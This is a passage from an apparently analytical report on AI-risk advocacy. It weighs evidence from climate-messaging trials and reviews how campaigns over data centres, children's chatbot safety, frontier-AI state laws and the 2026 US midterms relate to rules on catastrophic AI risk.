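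That estimate probably applies better to safety research and regulation than to a halt, which would also mean giving up any benefits of the most advanced AI. As the climate campaigner points out, nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. DuPont could expect to make money from replacements for CFCs, but an AI company that agrees not to build superintelligence has nothing similar to sell. Waging Nonviolence compares the technology industry's power with that of the fossil fuel industry, and AI companies asked to give up their most valuable product may well resist as hard as oil companies did.

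Another difference is that scientists could track the ozone hole and the world's temperature from year to year, so campaigners could show that the problem was getting worse and, for ozone, that the treaty was working. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI system is to escaping human control. Partial success may also be worth less with AI. Every ton of CFCs that a company didn't produce left more of the ozone layer intact, but a halt that exempts one AI developer may prevent nothing, as MIRI warned.

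## Whether making climate change feel close moved people to act

Advocates who want to lead with everyday AI harms assume that people act on a danger once it touches their own lives. For years, climate campaigners heard similar advice to talk about heatwaves in the audience's town instead of polar bears on melting ice. Researchers have since tested that advice and alternatives to it on tens of thousands of people. Their trials are the best evidence from outside AI on whether a danger has to feel near before people act on it.

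### Four kinds of distance

Psychological distance is how far something feels from oneself, here and now. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* divides it into four dimensions. The table shows how each applies to climate change and AI.

| Dimension | Why a danger feels far off | A climate message that brings it closer | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | It will happen much later | "Summers here are already hotter" | Perhaps only years away |
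| Space | It will happen somewhere else | A flood map of the reader's town | Everywhere at once |
| Social | It will happen to other kinds of people | An interview with a neighbour | Everyone, including the reader |
| Hypothetical | It may not happen at all | A photograph of a real flood | Nothing like it has happened |

According to construal level theory, people picture close things in concrete detail and distant things in general terms. Someone planning next year's holiday thinks about rest, but the night before leaving they think about their passport. Many psychologists inferred that a local, immediate message about climate change would make people more likely to act. The Australian Psychological Society, for example, recommends telling people how many more extremely hot days their own town now has, according to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023).

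*“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* argues that, according to the theory, making climate change feel close should change how people decide, not how willing they are to act. In two experiments, people who thought about climate change as distant relied more on their scepticism when judging the risk, while people who thought about it as close relied more on fear, and either scepticism or fear could lead someone to do nothing.

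The theory also doesn't fit AI well. Extinction would affect everyone everywhere, so it feels remote mostly because people doubt it will happen. A campaign about a local data centre makes AI feel physically closer, but it gives people no reason to think that AI could escape human control. Judging by the dial tests, a real incident addresses their doubt more directly.

### Reviews and field trials

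*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) is the most thorough challenge to the advice. It reviewed 27 opinion polls from around the world and found that most people already saw climate change as happening now and nearby. As early as 1997, almost half of Americans thought it had begun. People who saw it as more distant didn't necessarily do less about it, and in some studies those who thought about harm to faraway places were more willing to support action. The review also examined 30 studies and found very little evidence that making climate change feel closer led people to do more. According to UNSW, people who watched videos about local damage had much the same intentions as people who watched videos about distant damage.

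The advice may have lasted because surveys seem to support it. *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage* notes that surveys consistently find that people who feel far from the damage are less willing to act, whereas experiments give mixed results. The survey pattern may arise because people who already care about the climate are quicker to notice its effects nearby. The paper's own experiment, in Germany, did find that distance made people less willing to take low-cost actions.

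*The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* describes an experiment in which neither making the consequences feel imminent nor telling people what others do changed behaviour on its own. Together, they increased both people's intentions to act and the action they reported taking in the following weeks.

A much larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), compared 11 approaches in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance strengthened people's beliefs about climate change more than any other approach, though only by 2.3%. None of the approaches made people work harder at a tedious task that earned donations for tree planting, and several made them do less.

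The best result for localising comes from an Australian study, *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (Nobel and Hiscox, 2025). In late 2023, a bank emailed 12,985 homeowners in areas prone to wildfire. Half received a general message about protecting their property, and the other half received one that named their suburb. Naming the suburb doubled the share who clicked for more information, from 0.48% to 0.96%. That is a real change in behaviour but a small one, from 31 people to 62.

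However, the homeowners were learning to protect their own houses, not asking a government to prevent fires. An equivalent AI message would be "Voice-cloning scams are spreading in your town", and a reader might respond by agreeing on a password with their family. That would be useful, but it would do nothing to regulate AI companies. Making a threat feel close may prompt people to protect themselves, and a campaigner who fears catastrophe could mistake that for early political support.

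### Two trials of seventeen messages

Two American teams each compared 17 short exercises, though the exercises and measures differed between teams. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, randomly assigned 7,624 adults who believed in climate change to one of the exercises or to a group that did none. The social relevance exercise, in which people wrote about why climate headlines mattered to people they knew, had the strongest effect on sharing information. It made them 16% more willing to share the headlines on social media.

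A different exercise increased people's intentions to act the most, whether by driving less, donating or volunteering. In it, participants imagined living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. Writing a letter to a child they knew, for the child to read in 2050, was a close second. All six exercises that increased intentions to act involved thinking about the future.

Sinclair and colleagues had expected such exercises to work by making climate change feel closer, but the exercises didn't reduce how distant it felt in time, place or social terms. The one about a bad future did increase fear, anger and the sense of risk. This counts against the claim that people can't engage with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one, since these participants were also responding to an imagined future. The anger also fits Social Change Lab's finding that angry people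 were the most willing to act on AI.

These were intentions, though, and the sample leaned liberal and excluded people who denied climate change. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader group of 31,324 Americans and included some real actions. The control group watched a video about tying knots. The table shows which exercise did best for each type of action, mostly in points on a 0–100 scale.

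| Type of action | Most effective message | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Raising awareness, such as marching or sharing a video | Acting together has worked before and feels good | 10 points |
| Politics, such as petitions and letters | The same | 6 points |
| Money, such as donating or changing banks | America's nature is pure and sacred | 6 points |
| Lifestyle, such as flying less | Climate change will raise your household's costs | 6 points |
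| A real letter to a representative | Protecting nature is patriotic | From 41% to about 47% of people |

The last row converts a reported odds ratio of 1.27 into percentages. The order of the messages is less certain than it looks in the table, because in each of the first four rows the gap between the best and second-best message could have been due to chance.

Of these messages, the one about household costs comes closest to leading with everyday harms. Participants learned what climate change does to the price of energy, food and healthcare, then wrote about which effect would most disrupt their own lives. The message did best at changing what people said they would do at home, though it increased some kinds of advocacy too. It also said that the larger victories depend on acting together, so it doesn't test nearness alone. A message about the everyday benefits of climate action, such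 as jobs and cleaner air, had no detectable effect on any outcome.

Madalina Vlasceanu, who worked on both this trial and the 63-country one, told The Stanford Daily (*Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds*, 2026) that she had long assumed people needed to be scared into action, but that this "doesn't work" for collective action. That seems too strong, because imagining a frightening future did work in the other trial. The results may differ because that exercise put participants inside the scene, while the threat message in the larger trial described rising seas and droughts in general terms.

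The trials also had mixed results from telling people that their actions matter. Sinclair and colleagues found that telling people how much carbon each action saves convinced them the actions were effective, but didn't make them intend to do more. Goldwert and colleagues got their best results by combining examples of successful campaigns with the promise of friendship and good feeling. Their follow-up experiments suggested that neither worked as well alone. So an advocate probably needs to describe people winning something together, and a statistic about the effect of one phone call may not be enough.

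None of these effects was still clearly present two weeks later, but only about a quarter of participants answered the follow-up survey, too few to tell whether the effects had vanished or just shrunk. Repetition may help. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, people who received moral arguments recorded civic and political actions at a 34% higher rate than everyone else. They recorded at least one action on about 18 of the 56 days, compared with about 16 for everyone else, and many of the actions were small, such as looking up information or talking to a friend.

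### Extinction Rebellion's Facebook adverts

The largest of these trials took place during a real recruitment drive. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (*Tell don't ask*, 2026) worked with Extinction Rebellion to advertise local climate talks to more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The adverts ran for a week before each talk (LSE, *New insights on how climate movements can use social media*, 2026). Each user saw either a polite request or an instruction, such as "don't stand by idly", with a picture of a flood, a protest or a diverse group of people.

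Instructions drew more clicks than requests, and messages that combined an instruction with a flood drew the most. Shreedhar's explanation, in LSE's *Tell, don't ask* (2026), is that a polite tone doesn't suit an emergency, so people doubt the message. An advocate who says that AI might kill everyone and then politely invites people to learn more could have the same problem.

The trial compared different kinds of picture, so the flood picture's success doesn't show that making climate change feel close moved people to act. Every advert invited people to a talk in their own area, and no group saw a flood in a distant country. Cardiff had the weakest response despite facing a higher flood risk than the other cities. Shreedhar points out that a local risk won't move people who don't know about it or don't connect it with climate change. Similarly, a picture of a hospital shut down by hackers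 could fail to move an audience that has never heard of AI agents hacking anything.

The team could count clicks but not who came to the talks. An advert that makes someone briefly curious may bring no more people to a talk than a duller one.

### Personal stories and institutional causes

*The As-If Machine*, an October 2026 study, comes closer to AI risk because it dealt with dangers that most people hadn't experienced. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built a system that asks people about their lives, then helps them write a story in which a policy failure affects them. One experiment had 1,007 American participants and a story about waiting 14 months for a specialist doctor because of cuts to science funding. The other had 894 participants and a story about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write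 about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

The table shows how far the personalised stories moved people, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt | The expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the issue felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | The expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
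| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Both issues came to feel closer by about the same amount, but only satellite security gained much support. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years. Political ideology also explained more of people's views on science funding. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments didn't vary how settled people's opinions were. The experiments also measured only opinions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether people acted.

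Personal stories can also hide the cause of a problem. Ashkinaze and colleagues write that "the personal could overshadow the political." About 13% of participants' criticisms of the science-funding exercise were that they had concentrated on their own predicament and lost sight of funding as a policy. About 17% of the criticisms of the satellite exercise were that the story described the disruption but not how the attack caused it or how a policy could have prevented it.

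Researchers call a story about one case an episodic frame and an account of the wider pattern a thematic one. Suppose an advocate describes a boy who confides in a chatbot, becomes more isolated and dies. Listeners may conclude that his parents should have checked his phone. If the advocate adds that the company had seen warning signs in testing, released the product anyway and broke no law by doing so, listeners have a reason to want a different law. Adding this takes perhaps ten seconds, and without it even a very moving story about a present-day harm may lead only to parental controls.

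Detail can also make a story harder to believe. The 14-month wait helped some people imagine the problem, but others disbelieved it, and one participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Advocates who describe an AI takeover step by step will probably get both reactions.

Making a story more personal doesn't always change minds either. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from a stranger in 2050, or one from their own child in 2050. Among the 1,654 parents in the analysis, both letters increased empathy for future generations. Neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to charity, and the child's letter did no better than the stranger's. The analysis excluded almost a third of the eligible parents because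 they hadn't read both of the futures offered to them, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

### What carries over to AI

These trials could be a poor guide to warnings about an AI catastrophe, because most people already thought climate change was happening nearby and messages could do little to make it feel closer. Warnings about losing control of AI may have more effect, as the one about satellites did. But that advantage probably shrinks as AI gets more news coverage and the political parties take sides. Messages that would have changed minds in 2024 may fail now if opinions about AI have become as settled as those on science funding.

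Climate campaigners could also point to floods people had seen and suggest things they could do that week, such as flying less. No purchase or habit will protect a household from an AI that nobody can switch off, so the results on lifestyle changes are of little use to AI advocates. The results on petitions, letters and marches are more relevant, but the most successful climate message cited past victories, and AI campaigners have few. Residents have stopped data centres, but this does not prove that people can restrain the companies that wanted them.

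With those limits, the climate trials weaken the prediction that people will take political action on AI once it feels local and personal. They give more support to the prediction that people respond to a vivid scene with themselves in it, a direct instruction, and evidence that acting together works. An advocate could build such a message around job loss or a catastrophe. The trials therefore weaken one of the main reasons for not opening with extinction, which is that it feels remote, but they don't show that opening with it would work better.

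They also suggest that advocates should be careful about saying the public finds extinction too remote to care about. Anne van Valkengoed told Grist that the myth that the public sees climate change as a distant threat could help explain why people underestimate how many others are concerned, which may discourage them from organising. Similarly, the many Americans who worry about human survival have less reason to attend meetings if they keep hearing that nobody else is worried.

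## Whether campaigns over data centres and children lead to rules on catastrophic risk

Even if talking about everyday harms is the best way to get people to act, advocates who fear catastrophe need the resulting rules to make catastrophe less likely. The two largest public campaigns against AI so far concern data centres and children's use of chatbots. Both have won a lot since 2025, so we can check whether their victories led to anything broader.

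### The fight over data centres

In the first three months of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects worth about $130 billion. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), that roughly matched the total for all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the firm counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 by March. Legislators from both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban.

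Some of these projects may have stalled for other reasons. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, pointed out that permits or regulatory changes had held up many of the projects in an earlier Data Center Watch report. In several large cases, no local group had objected, and the company had withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby.

Opposition to data centres is broad. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans interviewed between 2 and 18 March 2026 opposed building one locally, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Majorities in both parties opposed local data centres, although more Democrats (56%) than Republicans (39%) were strongly opposed. Age, race, income and education made no meaningful difference.

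In April, Gallup asked people to explain their views on local data centres in their own words, and few opponents objected to AI as such. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, about a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were worries about AI. The question was about a local building, so people had little reason to bring up AI in general. But someone who worries about water may accept a data centre that recycles it, and that would not restrict the AI that the company trains there.

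On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 measures about data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that 40 of the votes went against the industry.

| Outcome | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approved a full or partial ban | 17 | Ohio (11), Kansas (3), California, Florida, Maine |
| Voters approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
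| Voters approved other limits, such as a local vote on large projects | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Voters refused a rezoning or other permission | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Voters opposed data centres in a non-binding vote | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio |

The result of 40 out of 41 exaggerates how hostile the average town is, because towns mostly vote on data centres where a project has already caused a dispute. Half of the measures were in Ohio, though opinion across the state seems similar. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

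None of the 41 measures dealt with how AI companies build or test their models. The movement's roots partly explain this. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers. Many of these organisers see a data centre as the latest of many unwanted industrial sites nearby.

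### Children's deaths as focusing events

The campaign to protect children from chatbots grew out of individual deaths. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, which offers artificial companions. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats that November, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

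California passed the first state law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in 2025. Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. They must also remind children every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 13 October and vetoed a stricter bill the same day. That bill would have barred children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm.

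Britain's Online Safety Act is the main example of a child's death leading to a broad law. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm online. Her father began speaking publicly about her death in January 2019, and in 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to it. The Act became law in October 2023. It requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children, and lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

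Ministers have added new offences to the law, and the government extended it to AI chatbots after people used Grok to make fake nude images. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, and the party Reform UK calls it censorship, but Parliament debated repeal and rejected it. This supports the technology founder's argument that public pressure can keep a law in force as well as get it passed.

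But a focusing event seems to help most when somebody has already drafted a bill. In both Britain and California, work on the new rules began before the event that made them famous. The British government published proposals on internet safety a month before Molly Russell died. A California senator introduced SB 243 in January 2025, seven months before the Raine lawsuit. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland found that earthquakes led Congress to discuss new policies more than hurricanes did, largely because earthquake scientists and engineers were organised and had proposals ready.

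People can easily give such events too much credit afterwards. San Francisco banned city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, before Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams in January 2020. Yet Waging Nonviolence describes the arrest of Williams, a Black man whom the software had misidentified, as a rallying point that led cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology.

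### Who campaigned for the frontier-AI laws

By the summer of 2026, three states had laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act followed in December with similar rules. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026 and became the first state to require annual independent audits.

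Anger about chatbots can't have started the California effort, which was under way eight months before Garcia's lawsuit. In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which was stronger than SB 53 and would have required safety testing. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. Newsom vetoed the bill later that year and asked a group of academics for advice. Wiener based the replacement bill, SB 53, partly on their report.

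Still, one of SB 53's sponsors started out campaigning on present-day harms. Encode, the youth organisation that Leicht admires, began in 2020 by opposing the use of a possibly biased algorithm in California's bail system. Its members later took up catastrophic risk without abandoning their concern about present-day harms.

Parents played a clearer part in New York, though they got involved late. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before the Raine lawsuit. That December, while Governor Kathy Hochul was seeking to weaken it, more than 150 parents asked her to sign it unchanged. Some of them had lost children after harm from chatbots or social media. The parents may have made it harder for Hochul to veto the bill, but she signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

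The data centre movement was still small when California and New York passed their bills. In the spring of 2025, Data Center Watch counted only 142 groups in 24 states. The movement could plausibly have helped only in Illinois, where legislators passed their law almost unanimously after the opposition had become national. But they could also have been copying California's and New York's laws.

Concern about child safety may have helped rules on catastrophic risk most by stopping a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium could have blocked two laws on frontier AI, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, neither of which was in force when the Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed to a compromise with the moratorium's main supporter, Ted Cruz, but abandoned it, saying that it could let technology companies continue to exploit children. She was protecting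 laws other than SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Some organisations and politicians have also widened their campaigns to include superintelligence. Food & Water Watch led more than 200 groups in calling for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, and now petitions Congress to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored bills for both measures. Their supporters have at least heard the argument about extinction from someone they already trusted, though we don't know how many accepted it.

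### Widening or satisfying demand

These cases help to test two rival accounts of what happens after campaigners win on a narrow issue. In the hopeful account, the win creates a regulator, and politicians later extend its powers because that is easier than setting up another one. In the pessimistic account, the win satisfies people, as the retraining fund satisfied Maria the bookkeeper, or a company moves the activity they objected to somewhere else.

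The Online Safety Act only partly supports the hope that campaigns over children lead to rules on catastrophic risk. Since Molly Russell's death, the government has extended its plans from content that harms children to fraud, abusive images and chatbots, all of which harm particular people online. Ofcom doesn't check whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a virus. The AI Security Institute does study these dangers, but it grew out of the 2023 summit and the government's concern about advanced AI, not out of child safety. Its tests depend on companies' cooperation, because Britain still has no general law on frontier models.

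American policy on social media is less encouraging. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises the technology journalist Casey Newton's argument that a decade of anger at social media companies never produced meaningful regulation from Congress, so the job fell to judges and juries. A broad children's safety bill passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 but never got a vote in the House. Courts may fill some of the gap. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a child with addictive products. But courts, like the Superfund law, mostly act after the damage is done.

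President Trump's executive order of December 2025 shows how politicians could satisfy the two popular campaigns and leave out catastrophic risk. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to propose a federal law overriding them. Officials were to exempt state laws on child safety and most state rules on data centre infrastructure, but the order gave no such protection to frontier laws such as SB 53. In July 2025 the moratorium had threatened all these laws at once, so supporters of each had a reason to oppose it. Parents whose state can keep its chatbot law have less reason to defend SB 53.

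Data centres can also move abroad, as Leicht warned, or "even into space", as Newton put it. A very widespread ban might still slow AI development without any law on AI itself. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of America's planned growth in data centre capacity. Advocates of a pause might welcome that delay. But companies short of computing power could keep training their most advanced models and offer less to ordinary customers. The public would then notice the shortage without much reduction in risk.

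How much carries over also depends on which tools a campaign wins.

| Tool | Use against everyday harms | Use against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Counting chatbot users referred to crisis services | Reporting a stolen model or a loss of control |
| Independent audits | Checking protections for children | Checking a developer's safety procedures |
| Testing before release | Seeing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm | Seeing whether a model can help make weapons or evade supervision |
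| Whistleblower protection | Revealing that a company ignored risks to children | Revealing that a company hid dangerous test results |
| Age checks | Keeping children off a service | Almost none |
| Siting rules | Protecting water, land and electricity bills | Little, unless they slow construction in many places |

The first four tools overlap in form, but their details can keep them separate, as California's two laws show. SB 243 requires companies to report each year, from July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. SB 53 requires companies to report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The legislature passed both laws within days of each other, but neither office gained the other's powers or expertise. Advocates who want a child-safety law to help with catastrophic risk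 would probably have to ask for a shared regulator, or a definition of "incident" that covers both kinds of harm, while politicians are still drafting the bill.

### What candidates said in the 2026 midterms

Most candidates who advertised about AI in the 2026 midterms seem to have talked about data centres, household bills and corruption. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on adverts about data centres in the general election, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). Nearly all the adverts were negative, and the tracking firm AdImpact couldn't identify one that made an openly positive case.

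Both parties attacked data centres, as NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reported in September, but Democrats spent far more on it. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describes an analysis of 717 campaigns that ran digital adverts mentioning data centres, of which 636 were critical and 10 defended them. The article counts 342 Democratic campaigns, 236 Republican and 58 others. These add up to 636, so they are probably the critical campaigns alone. If so, Republicans ran 37% of the critical campaigns, but they accounted for only 16% of the spending AdImpact counted, with $28 million against the Democrats' $140 million. Local opposition to data centres comes from both parties, but the national campaign against them is already mostly Democratic, and environmental causes lost Republican support in the same way.

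Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found the same imbalance in a broader set of adverts about the technology industry. The group, which campaigns for stricter rules and helped organise the parents' letter in New York, counted 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns that used such messages. The most common messages linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates also spoke about protecting children, AI's role in denying health coverage, or AI's dangers. The researchers could easily have missed adverts about catastrophe, because they searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", not for "superintelligence" or "extinction".

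One committee did campaign on a question that matters directly for catastrophic risk. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) describes a $4 million campaign by Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, against four House Republicans who had voted for the budget bill containing the moratorium on state AI laws. The group's polls in the four districts found that voters were more concerned about efforts to block state regulation than about data centre disputes. Tomorrow Together had a reason to publish that result, and voters may have been thinking of chatbots or scams when they supported state laws. But the result suggests that advocates can raise a fairly technical question about who regulates AI without presenting it as a dispute over a local data centre.

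| Contest | The AI issue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | Sherrod Brown called Jon Husted "the face of data centers" | Brown won |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline" | Graham lost |
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
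| Six congressional races | Tomorrow Together opposed Republicans, including Husted | It won all six |

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First, a rival of Leading the Future, spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. The best-funded attempt to send a frontier-safety legislator to Congress failed, but voters chose someone with a similar message, so the result doesn't show that they rejected that message.

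Money didn't guarantee the industry success. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI committees had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. But a committee's overall win rate can mislead. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92% after winning all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

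Tomorrow Together's perfect record needs similar caution, because Democrats did extremely well almost everywhere, winning both houses of Congress amid anger about prices, corruption and a conflict with Iran. A group that opposed six Republicans in such a year would have done well whatever its adverts were about. To find out whether the message helped, researchers would have to compare the swing in those races with that in similar places without AI adverts.

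*AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in one poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same of corruption and the cost of living. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the 56% could include many voters thinking mainly of their electricity bills. Hashim concludes that AI didn't decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

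But politicians can act on an issue even if it didn't win them the election. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill regulating frontier models in the first months of 2027 and thinks Trump might even sign it. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the House's progressive Democrats and wants to ban superintelligence, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". When the new majority takes office, it will have strong support for limits on data centres but much less evidence of what its voters want done about AI models.
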